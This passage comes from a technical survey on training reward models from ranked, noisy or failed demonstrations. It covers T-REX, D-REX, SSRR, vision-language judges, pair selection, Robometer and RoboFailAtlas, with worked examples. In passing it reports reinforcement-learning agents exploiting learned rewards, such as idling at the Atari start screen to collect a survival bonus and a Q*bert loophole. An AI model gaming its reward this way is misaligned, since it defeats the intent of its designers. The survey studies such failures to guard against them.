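| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,072 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 973 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 1,123 | 624 |

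D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks without any judge. This is less impressive in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, where a control that rewarded only staying alive also beat the best demonstration. Noisy players die sooner, and a reward model could learn that without learning much else about the game. The D-REX score in Q*bert also depends on a known loophole. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because an agent in those games can prolong the episode indefinitely by doing nothing, and the control scored close to zero.

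The ranking also needed some human input. In Atari, the learned reward function often gave the agent a small reward for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. Brown, Goo and Niekum therefore added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. For the robots, they discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because their order is unreliable.

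### The objection that order ignores distance

In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020), the complaint is that D-REX records exactly how much noise went into each run and then uses only the order. Their theorem concerns three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Hold $r_1$ and $r_3$ fixed. The part of the Bradley-Terry loss that depends on the middle run is

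$$L(r_2) = \ln\left(1+e^{\,r_2-r_1}\right) + \ln\left(1+e^{\,r_3-r_2}\right)$$

The first term penalises a middle run that scores close to the best one or above it, and the second penalises one that scores close to the worst or below it. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the derivative is

$$\frac{dL}{dr_2} = \sigma(r_2-r_1) - \sigma(r_3-r_2)$$

Since $\sigma$ always increases, this is zero only when $r_2 - r_1 = r_3 - r_2$, that is, when

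$$r_2 = \frac{r_1+r_3}{2}$$

The result does not include the noise levels. If the cleanest run has a predicted return of 10 and the noisiest has 0, the loss pulls the middle run's predicted return to 5, whether that run had 50 per cent noise or 1 per cent. A run with 1 per cent noise should score nearly 10.

Unless the end returns are held fixed, no finite returns minimize the loss. Returns of 2, 1 and 0 give a total loss of 0.753 over the three pairs. Doubling the gaps between adjacent returns to 2 lowers the loss to 0.272, gaps of 5 lower it to 0.013, and wider gaps bring it arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, a penalty on large weights or early stopping keeps the gaps from growing indefinitely.

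The theorem also treats the three returns as numbers that can be set independently, whereas a reward model has to compute them from the states in each run. A run with 1 per cent noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one, so it would be hard for a network that scores states to give it a return halfway down the range. On the robot tasks, the 0.3 rule removes the comparison between those two runs. The theorem therefore shows a bias in the loss, but how much that bias affects a trained network has to be tested by experiment.

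### SSRR: fitting the curve

Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) tries to recover the distances. It begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and, against it, a reward model to tell the two apart. SSRR runs the policy at various noise levels and uses the AIRL reward to estimate the return of each run. It then fits an S-shaped curve to those estimates,

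$$f(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+\exp(-k(\eta-x_0))} + y_0$$

where $\eta$ is the noise level, $c$ sets the height of the curve, $k$ its steepness, and $x_0$ and $y_0$ its position. Finally, it trains a new reward model so that the predicted return of each run comes as close as possible to the curve's value at that noise level. The curve smooths out errors in the AIRL estimates.

To justify the S-curve, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. The curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in true return on average, against 81.2 per cent for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. They also added noise to AIRL's policy during training, so that its reward model would be trained on worse behaviour, and called this version Noisy-AIRL.

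The table shows how well the learned rewards correlated with the true ones. Each loss appears with two sources of noisy runs, the cloned policy that D-REX normally uses and the Noisy-AIRL policy that SSRR uses.

| Robot | Ranking loss, cloned runs (D-REX) | Curve fitting, cloned runs | Ranking loss, Noisy-AIRL runs | Curve fitting, Noisy-AIRL runs (SSRR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
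| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

With cloned runs, the two losses do about equally well or equally badly. On Hopper, nearly all of SSRR's advantage comes from better runs, and only on Ant does curve fitting make a dramatic difference with the same data. So the halfway bias is real but cannot account for most of the gap between the two methods. (The introduction of the paper credits D-REX with 0.797 on Hopper, a figure that belongs to runs from ordinary AIRL.)

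Agents trained on the SSRR reward reached returns of 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. But for both methods, Chen and colleagues trained five rewards and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, which is possible only when the true reward is known. They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts, compared with 20 per cent for AIRL, and its successful strokes returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations.

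### Bad behaviour that noise does not produce

The same researchers, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, soon criticised random noise itself in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021). They note that noise does little harm while a robot is idle and a lot during a difficult movement, so the damage depends on luck. No amount of noise is likely to produce the worst behaviour either. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards does worse.

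S3RR trains several AIRL policies, handicapping them to different degrees with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a stronger penalty on the network's weights. It treats the degree of handicap as the noise level and assumes that more handicapped policies perform worse. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty gave a correlation of 0.996 and an agent that scored 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. On Ant, all three handicaps produced agents that scored about 950, well below the demonstrations' average of 1,298. The assumed order was sometimes wrong, as when an AIRL policy with a penalty of 10 acted at random while one with a penalty of 100 performed well.

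### Success marks, confidence scores and a demonstrator who always wins

An outcome label can be as simple as a success mark from a sensor or a person or, for a software agent, from an automatic test or a user's reaction. Success marks rank every success above every failure, but they don't rank successes against each other or failures against each other. If six of twelve recordings succeed, the marks order 36 of the 66 pairs. If only one succeeds, they order 11, and if none does, they order none, which is a serious limitation when all the demonstrators are poor. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) add in *R2S-Eval* that two failed attempts can differ greatly in how close they came to succeeding, and two successful ones in how smoothly they went.

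Confidence scores are finer than success marks because a gap between 0.9 and 0.6 shows how far apart two demonstrations are, as well as which ranks higher. Wu and colleagues (2019) attached such scores to crowd-sourced demonstrations to estimate how likely each was to be optimal. Chen and colleagues object that the scores people give are often unreliable.

A program can also rank clips without a judge by assuming that whatever the demonstrator did is better than whatever the agent does. Ibarz and colleagues used this rule at the start of training, when their agent had only cloned the demonstrations. The annotator compared 500 pairs of the agent's clips. The program then matched each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and marked the demonstration as better, which tripled the number of labels without more work from the annotator.

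The extra labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent rarely scores points by itself and the demonstrators were good. In Private Eye, using comparisons without these labels seriously hurt performance. The labels hurt performance in Breakout, because the human demonstrators averaged only 38 points and never dug a tunnel through the wall to bounce the ball behind it, as the best players do. They made no significant difference in the other games.

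Because the rule compares clips of under two seconds, it can rank an idle moment in a good demonstration above the agent's best shot. It also becomes false when the agent overtakes the demonstrator, which is a reason to apply it only to early attempts. A network may also learn any visible difference between demonstrations and the agent's clips. Ibarz and colleagues found by accident that the agent itself was sensitive to such differences. When they masked the on-screen score slightly differently in the demonstrations and in the agent's frames, the agent's score fell to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

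### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, now do much of this judging for robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested whether thirteen of them could tell if a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

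The models did well when the result depended on which object had moved and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to label the attempt a success, and more reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the relevant region raised the best score only from 0.773 to 0.797.

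The errors can also go the other way. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 judged 100 clips of real robots and recognised 90 per cent of the failures but only 66 per cent of the successes. This harms ranking less than it might seem to. If the errors are independent, the model would order a true success and a true failure correctly 59 per cent of the time, tie them 37 per cent and reverse them only 3 per cent. The greater problem is that it would rank one of two true successes above the other 45 per cent of the time, for no good reason.

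Such models also make cruder mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026), which studies them as sources of reward, reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt that left a drawer closed and two out of five to one that opened it.

Training a judge on robot attempts helps mainly with familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a judge on 52,598 records of such attempts, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2 per cent on new attempts by the same model of robot. On unfamiliar robots and laboratories, the judge ranked a random success above a random failure 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent before training. Similarly, in *FailBench*, all five judges built to detect failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest.

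A model can also compare two recordings directly. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, the model first describes the smoothness, progress and visible contact in each video, then chooses between the descriptions. The Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking of policies. The program shuffles the order of the videos, which is a sensible precaution given the results in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). In that paper, small models chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of their labels on four simulated robot-arm tasks. Shuffling stops this bias from favouring one policy, but the labels are still mostly noise.

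How accurately a model ranks two recordings depends on how they differ. *PRIMT* (2025) found that vision-language models label more accurately when the trajectories look different, while language models working from text do better when the trajectories differ in how events unfold over time. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL was right 74.4 per cent of the time about preferences for keeping near or away from objects, but only 63.9 per cent of the time about the style of a path. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model trained partly on synthetic pairs, beat a prompted GPT-5-mini by 27 per cent in average accuracy on recordings of different quality. But GPT-5-mini saw only the last frame of each recording, so the comparison is little evidence of how well it would judge a full video.

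| Source of the order | Assumption | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden true score | The score measures what people want | Almost nothing in a game, but rarely available elsewhere | Ignores whatever the score leaves out |
| Human comparisons | People can see which recording is better | 396 judgements per game in the T-REX crowd study | Shared mistakes, which voting preserves |
| Order in time | The demonstrator keeps improving | Time stamps | Setbacks and plateaus count as progress |
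| Amount of noise | The clone beats random play, and noise makes it worse | A cloned policy and about 100 extra runs | Harmless noise counts as damage, and the worst behaviour is missing |
| Success or failure | Someone or something can check the result | One check per recording | No order among failures or among successes |
| Confidence scores | The numbers mean the same for every recording | One number per labelled demonstration | Badly calibrated numbers |
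| Demonstrator beats agent | The demonstrator is better in every clip | Nothing beyond the demonstrations | Penalises an agent that has found a better way |
| Vision-language model | The images show what decides the result | One or more model queries per recording or pair | Missed contact, a bias towards one verdict or one position |

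## Which pairs of trajectories should train the reward model?

Random pairs are a good default, and more sophisticated selection rules don't consistently do better. It matters more that the two trajectories in a pair differ in quality and little else. If the better one is usually longer, or usually comes from a different laboratory, the reward model can learn to predict the labels from length or laboratory instead of quality.

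### What the redundant pairs do

Adding up differences in return shows why the 11 pairs of neighbours in a ranking of twelve recordings imply the other 55. Write $\hat J_k$ for the predicted return of recording $k$, counting from the worst (1) to the best (12). If the reward model orders all neighbours correctly, every difference $\hat J_{k+1}-\hat J_k$ is positive. When neighbouring differences are added, the terms in the middle cancel:

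$$(\hat J_3-\hat J_2)+(\hat J_4-\hat J_3)+(\hat J_5-\hat J_4)=\hat J_5-\hat J_2>0$$

The same sum works for any two recordings.

The other 55 pairs still affect training, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of each gap as well as its sign. An untrained network gives every recording about the same return, so each pair pushes the better recording up by 0.5 and the worse one down by 0.5. With only neighbouring pairs, recordings 2 to 11 each win one comparison and lose one, so their pushes cancel and the first training step uses only the best and worst recordings. With all 66 pairs, recording $k$ wins $k-1$ comparisons and loses $12-k$, for a net push of $k-6.5$. This ranges from −5.5 for the worst recording to 5.5 for the best, so all twelve contribute from the start.

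The extra pairs also limit the damage from a wrong label. Suppose a judge labels only neighbours and wrongly puts recording 7 below recording 6. That false comparison is then the only link between the top and bottom halves of the ranking. Of the 36 pairs with one recording from each half, one is reversed and 35 are undetermined. If the judge labels all 66 pairs separately, the labels on those 35 pairs still rank the top half above the bottom half.

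This protection depends on people judging pairs separately, as the crowd workers who compared the T-REX recordings did. If a program derives all 66 labels from one ranked list, a recording placed three positions too high produces three wrong pairs, and no other pair contradicts them.

### Clear pairs or close ones?

T-REX draws its pairs at random. In a ranking of twelve recordings, two random ones are on average 4.3 places apart, and only one pair in six consists of neighbours. Random pairs therefore tend to have a fairly clear order, which helps when the judge is unreliable. If neighbours differ by 0.5 in true return, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model orders them correctly 62 per cent of the time, and recordings four places apart 88 per cent of the time.

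Some researchers go further and set a minimum gap. For the simulated robots in D-REX, Brown, Goo and Niekum required the noise levels of the two trajectories to differ by at least 0.3, which left 105 of the 190 combinations of levels. They report that this rule made training more stable, but they give no results without it. Their Atari experiments did not need the rule because the five noise levels were already at least 0.23 apart.

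Pairs with similar returns can also be useful. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the difference in return is proportional to $P(1-P)$. This product is 0.25 when the two trajectories are equally good and only 0.045 when their returns differ by 3, because the judge's answer is then almost certain in advance. The two trajectories must still differ in content, since comparing two nearly identical Breakout games reveals nothing.

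Selecting hard pairs is less useful when the rankings already exist. The push on a pair is $1-P$, so a pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 5 gets a push of only 0.007, while a pair that it orders wrongly by a margin of 2 gets 0.88. The loss therefore already concentrates on hard pairs, and dropping the easy ones mostly saves computation. It may also do harm, because the pairs that a well-trained model keeps getting wrong are the most likely to be mislabelled. Neither the T-REX paper nor the D-REX paper compares neighbouring or hard pairs with random ones.

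### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Selection can save more when each new comparison takes a person's time. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels they had so far. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

Disagreement between reward models is a better reason to label a pair than uncertainty alone. If three models give clip B a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being better, a label will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the clips may be equally good, and the label will be close to random. However, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance on some tasks than choosing them at random. They call the method a crude approximation to their goal of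 asking the questions whose answers would be most valuable.

More recent tests use language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and in its online form the model in training generates the answers. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random pairs with an active rule for online DPO. The rule picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in predicted reward. The paper tests it on four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. Compared with random pairs, the rule did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

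The active rule did prevent some collapses. When Oh and colleagues used random pairs to train Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With the active rule, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models and used a small ensemble to predict each answer's quality and the uncertainty of the prediction. One of their rules, DeltaUCB, selects the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality. Suppose the predictions are 2 ± 1 for answer X, 0 ± 0.2 for Y and 0.5 ± 2 for Z. X could be as good as 3 and Z as bad as −1.5, a gap of 4.5, while the gap between X and Y is at most 3.2.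 The rule therefore selects X and Z, although Y has the lowest predicted quality.

On average over four sets of prompts, DeltaUCB and a similar rule based on random sampling beat both random selection and rules that select the most uncertain pair. The two rules matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

Both studies chose answers with a large predicted difference, so that selection method cannot explain why only one of them beat random choice. The pool of candidate answers is a likelier reason. The first study's answers all came from one model, so any two were probably similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues used models of very different sizes, including one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Ranked demonstrations by players ranging from beginner to competent look more like the second pool, but nobody has shown that the result carries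 over to them.

Active rules can also perform very differently from one another. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests a new rule by using the resulting reward model to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The new rule's advantage was largest over selective sampling, another active rule, and smaller over D-optimal design, a classical method for choosing the most informative set of measurements. The baselines included random choice, so if selective sampling was the weakest of them, it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

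Researchers can also choose pairs by where the trajectories come from. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares trajectories from the current policy with trajectories from a trusted reference policy.

### Using the whole list at once

A ranking does not have to be split into pairs at all. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the best recording out of all of them, then the best of those that remain. For three recordings ranked A, B, C from worst to best, the probability of the ranking is

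$$P = \frac{e^{\hat J(C)}}{e^{\hat J(A)}+e^{\hat J(B)}+e^{\hat J(C)}}\cdot\frac{e^{\hat J(B)}}{e^{\hat J(A)}+e^{\hat J(B)}}$$

An untrained model correctly gives this ranking a probability of 1/6, because three recordings have six possible orders. Splitting the ranking into three separate pairs gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, because the pairwise calculation includes two impossible outcomes: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. The difference is much larger with twelve recordings, where the starting loss is 20.0 for the list and 45.7 for the 66 pairs. The pairwise loss therefore treats one ranking as more than twice as much evidence as it is. This favors using lists, but the T-REX and D-REX experiments did not include them.

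A simpler remedy is to keep pairs from the same source together. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who trained the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, had people rank four to nine answers to each prompt. When they shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each answer appeared in many pairs. They then processed all the pairs from one prompt in a single step, and accuracy on new comparisons improved. This also saves computation, since comparing twelve recordings takes 12 evaluations if the model processes them together, instead of 132 if it processes each of the 66 pairs separately.

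### Same task, same start, same length

Anything two trajectories share cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the reward model learns only from their differences. The label should therefore reflect the most visible difference. If one video shows a robot folding a towel and the other shows it stirring a pot, the judge's answer depends mainly on which task the robot was supposed to do.

The starting point matters for a similar reason. A Breakout clip that begins with half the wall gone looks better than one that begins with a full wall, whatever the player does next. Wilson and colleagues (2012) assumed they could reset the system to any state, so both trajectories could start from the same one. Christiano and colleagues could not do this in their more complex simulations, so their clips usually started in different states. They acknowledge that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret,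 but their agents still learned. T-REX restricts where in each episode its segments may start.

Unequal length is the easiest difference for a reward model to exploit, because the predicted return is a sum over frames. Suppose the better game lasts 1,500 frames and the worse one 1,000, and the model gives every frame a reward of 0.01 regardless of what is on the screen. The predicted returns are then 15 and 10, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. The model has learned that longer is better and nothing else about the game. For a task in which faster is better, a constant reward of −0.01 works just as well. Recordings of equal length remove this shortcut, because a constant reward then adds the same amount to both returns.

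Episode length can still affect the agent's total reward when the training pairs have matching lengths, because the agent's own episodes can vary in length. In the Atari experiments with D-REX, Brown, Goo and Niekum passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The agent therefore received a positive reward for every frame, even if the reward model had learned no bias toward long games. To account for this, they ran the control that gave a reward of 1 for every step.

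Christiano and colleagues went further and removed variable-length episodes from their experiments. If an episode ends when a simulated robot falls over, the ending itself reveals part of the task. They instead let the episode continue and penalized falling, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. In Atari, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent.

### Robometer: comparisons between a million trajectories

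*Robometer*, released in March 2026, applies several of these ideas to robots that handle objects. Its dataset contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. The reward model starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, and is trained with three losses.

The progress loss uses successful demonstrations and assumes steady progress from start to finish, so the target at frame $t$ of $T$ is $t/T$. That assumption doesn't hold for a failed attempt, which may get close to the goal and then drop the object. The comparison loss can use failed attempts because it requires only that a success rank above a failure. A smaller third loss trains the model to detect when the task is complete.

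The researchers build the comparisons in three ways, without new human labels:

- **Different outcome.** Both videos show attempts at the same instruction, and one succeeded or got further than the other.
- **Different instruction.** Both robots may have done well, but only one did what the instruction asks. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so the model cannot rely on the look of a laboratory.
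- **Rewound video.** One version of a successful attempt runs forwards. The other runs forwards and then partly backwards, or backwards throughout, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

To remove the length cue, the researchers select a random stretch of each trajectory and take eight evenly spaced frames from it, so a ten-second attempt and a one-minute attempt have the same length. However, the model then cannot easily distinguish a quick success from a slow one and may miss a brief event between two frames. The researchers list very long tasks, in which the model would have to remember a particular event, as a limitation.

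Comparisons are also less sensitive to when a recording stops. In some datasets, the camera keeps recording for varying times after the robot has finished, which makes the $t/T$ targets inaccurate. These datasets, one of which has 108,118 trajectories, were used only for comparisons.

Robometer's comparison loss differs from the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately. Its network takes both videos together as input and outputs one number for which is better, while a separate part of the network outputs the progress at each frame. A comparison label therefore affects the frame-by-frame rewards only through the layers that the two parts share. Robometer also tests the usual loss, which reached a Kendall's τ of 0.33, compared with 0.64 for the joint comparison. Kendall's τ is 1 when a model orders all the recordings correctly, about 0 for guessing and −1 for a complete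 reversal.

The most informative experiment adds the ingredients one at a time. The first two columns cover robots and scenes from three institutions that were not in the training data, and the next two cover simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 benchmark. The gap is the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

| Training | τ, new scenes | Gap, new scenes | τ, simulation | Gap, simulation |
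|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress loss only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Comparison loss added | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The middle row gives the clearest evidence that comparisons help, because both models in that step learned only from successful attempts. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.31 means that the model orders about 66 per cent of pairs correctly, and 0.54 means about 77 per cent. The last row adds new recordings as well as new comparisons, so its gain can't be attributed to the loss alone.

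Leaving out only the rewound videos lowered τ on the new scenes from 0.64 to 0.48. Leaving out only the pairs with different instructions lowered it to 0.56, and leaving out only those with different outcomes lowered it to 0.59. Surprisingly, the artificial failures mattered more than the real ones, perhaps because a video and its rewound version match in everything except how the task goes.

The best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, reached a τ of 0.50 on the new scenes. Much of Robometer's lead comes from its larger dataset, since it scored only 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data.

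Robometer also improved robot learning. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, a robot arm's success rate at moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent with RoboReward's. When the task was to put corn in a pot and then add the lid, success rose from 20 to 70 per cent with Robometer and did not improve with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the 85 and 55 per cent rates represent 17 and 11 successes.

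These comparisons test Robometer as a whole. To test its components, the researchers trained agents on two simulated tasks, five times each, with the reward models from the table. Agents learned faster with the full model than with either reduced version.

### RoboFailAtlas: labelling failures instead of comparing them

In *RoboFailAtlas* (November 2026), Zhao, Zhao and colleagues use failures without any comparison loss. They collected 124,354 simulated attempts at 85 tasks, and 85,969 of the attempts failed. For 29,500 attempts, they recorded what went wrong, when it happened, which condition of the task remained unmet and whether the robot recovered. They distinguish 36 types of failure. For example, never gripping an object is a separate type from losing the grip later.

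This is far more detailed than "B is better than A", but it takes more work. A Gemini model drafted the labels, and people checked samples and corrected the drafts that automatic checks flagged. On a sample that people reviewed independently, the drafts agreed with the final human labels 82.2 per cent of the time, while the human annotators agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time.

The reward model predicts progress $\hat A$, success $\hat T$ and the failure labels. At each check $k$, the agent receives

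$$r_k = \hat A_k-\hat A_{k-1}+d_k\hat T_k-p_k^{\text{type}}-d_k\,p_k^{\text{out}}$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the episode and 0 before it. The agent earns reward for new progress and for final success. It pays a penalty $p^{\text{type}}$ when the model detects a failure and $p^{\text{out}}$ for conditions that remain unmet at the end.

Zhao and colleagues trained policies with PPO on five tasks and tested each on 100 scenes per task. Average success was 50.6 per cent with this reward, 40.8 per cent with the simulator's success signal and 40.0 per cent with a learned reward for progress and success only. The failure labels did not improve the progress estimates, which had an average error of 0.096 with the labels and 0.086 without them. This suggests that the penalties themselves helped the agent.

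The gain is also uneven. Compared with the simulator's signal, success rose by 24 points on adjusting a bottle and by 15 on pressing a stapler. The average gain across the five tasks was 9.8 points, so gains on the other three averaged only about 3 points, which is small for a test on 100 scenes.

Zhao and colleagues also tested Robometer on their simulated tasks. Of the four outside models, it had the largest error in estimating progress, 0.34, but was the best at separating success from failure. It ranked a random success above a random failure 75 per cent of the time. One would expect this if comparisons teach a model the order of attempts better than the distance between them, although the four models also differ in their training data. The RoboFailAtlas model did so 99 per cent of the time, but it had been trained on 23,608 attempts at the same 50 tasks, so the test does not show that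 detailed failure labels are better than comparisons.

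## What goes wrong when a whole episode's label is put on part of it?

A segment that inherits its episode's label can get the wrong one, because performance varies within an episode. For the simulated robots in T-REX, Brown and colleagues cut 50-step segments from 1,000-step episodes, and for nearly all the Atari games they cut segments of 50 to 100 observations. In each pair of segments, they labeled the one from the higher-ranked episode as better, without checking the segments themselves. They call the results "noisy preference labels", but argue that having many of them allows a large network to learn from a few demonstrations.

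The 6,000 segment pairs for each game repeat only 66 original judgements about 91 times each, so the gain in data is smaller than it looks. If a judge ranks two recordings the wrong way round, all the copies repeat the mistake. The extra segments do add variety in the frames, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the recordings. For the robots, Brown and colleagues also averaged the rewards of five networks, each trained on a different random sample of segments. Averaging reduces errors due to an unlucky sample, but all five networks use labels taken from whole recordings, so they share any errors this causes.

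### Two episodes of six steps

Suppose the worse of two episodes has step rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the better one has 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The returns are 1 and 2, so the ranking is correct. Each episode contains five segments of two steps, with these partial returns:

| First step of the segment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse episode | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

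Pairing every segment of one episode with every segment of the other gives 25 pairs. The inherited label is right in 9 of them, where the segment from the better episode has the higher partial return. The segments tie in 13 pairs, and the label is reversed in the other 3, because the segment with the worse episode's only reward is paired with a segment of the better episode that has no reward.

A reward model can still learn something useful from these labels. Suppose it can only distinguish rewarded steps from unrewarded ones, and gives each rewarded step a reward of $w$ and each unrewarded step 0. The Bradley-Terry loss over the 25 pairs is lowest when $w$ is about 1.0. The model correctly learns to give rewarded steps the higher reward because the 9 right labels outweigh the 3 reversed ones.

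The true reward fits these labels badly. Even at the best value of $w$, its average loss is 0.60 per pair, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A network that recognised which episode a frame came from, perhaps by a difference in lighting, could get the loss close to zero by rewarding every frame of the better episode. Training favours this solution mainly because of the ties, where one empty stretch is labelled better than another and the network can fit the label only by finding some other difference between them. With whole episodes, scaling up the true reward can also bring the loss close to zero. A network could still learn to recognise the episode, but the labels would no longer favour doing so.

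### T-REX's rule about starting times

In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues restricted which segments could be paired. They drew a segment at random from the worse episode, then one of equal length from the better episode that started at the same time step or later. They report, without giving figures, that this worked better than unrestricted pairing, and they suggest two reasons. The first is that the rule excludes comparisons between a late part of a bad game and an early part of a good one. In Breakout, such a pair might show a half-demolished wall and an untouched one, with the untouched wall labelled as better. The second is that the rule encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

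In the six-step example, the rule leaves 15 of the 25 pairs. It removes one correctly labeled pair and nine ties, but keeps all three pairs with reversed labels because the worse episode earned its reward at the very start.

| Pairs | Right | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25, equally likely | 36% | 52% | 12% |
| The 15 allowed pairs, equally likely | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| The 15 allowed pairs, drawn as in T-REX | 67% | 21% | 12% |

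If the allowed pairs are equally likely, the rule raises the shares of both right and reversed labels. But T-REX draws each pair containing a late segment of the worse episode more often, because such a segment has few permitted partners. With T-REX's order of drawing, the share of reversed labels stays at 12 per cent and the best-fitting $w$ rises to about 1.4.

The rule helps here because the better episode earns its reward late. If the better episode instead had rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the worse one had 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, the counts without the rule would be the same as before, and so would the best-fitting $w$. With the rule, only 13 per cent of the labels drawn would be right and 20 per cent would be reversed. The best-fitting $w$ would then be slightly negative, so an agent trained on this reward would avoid the steps that earn points.

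The preference for later frames comes from how the rule selects segments. In the six-step example, the opening segment appears five times as often on the losing side of a pair as on the winning side, while the last segment appears more than twice as often on the winning side as on the losing side. The network therefore learns to give low rewards to anything typical of an opening. T-REX's learned rewards fit this pattern. In Breakout, the frame with the lowest predicted reward showed an intact wall, and in Space Invaders it showed the start of a game with every alien alive. These rewards make sense for games where progress is visible and hard to lose.

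In a game that a player can lose, later states can be worse than earlier ones. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin et al., 2025) studies capture-the-flag between teams of two boats and criticises D-REX, which uses the same rule. If two noisy teams lose, one by two captures and the other by five, the rule can pair the end of the narrower defeat, when the team is two captures behind, with the start of the heavier one, when the score is still level. The inherited label favours the end of the narrower defeat. Since early segments are mostly ranked lower in such pairs, the learned reward tends not to fall below its starting level, even when a team is being beaten.

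### When the average segment is right

The strongest argument for inherited labels is that their errors average out. In the original six-step example, the average two-step segment has a partial return of 0.6 in the better episode and 0.2 in the worse one. If two episodes are equally long and their rewards are spread fairly evenly, the episode with the higher return always has the higher average partial return too. Crowley and colleagues note that tasks such as HalfCheetah and Hopper consist of one motion repeated many times, so a short segment can contain the whole motion. A robot that runs faster over 1,000 steps probably also runs faster in most 50-step segments.

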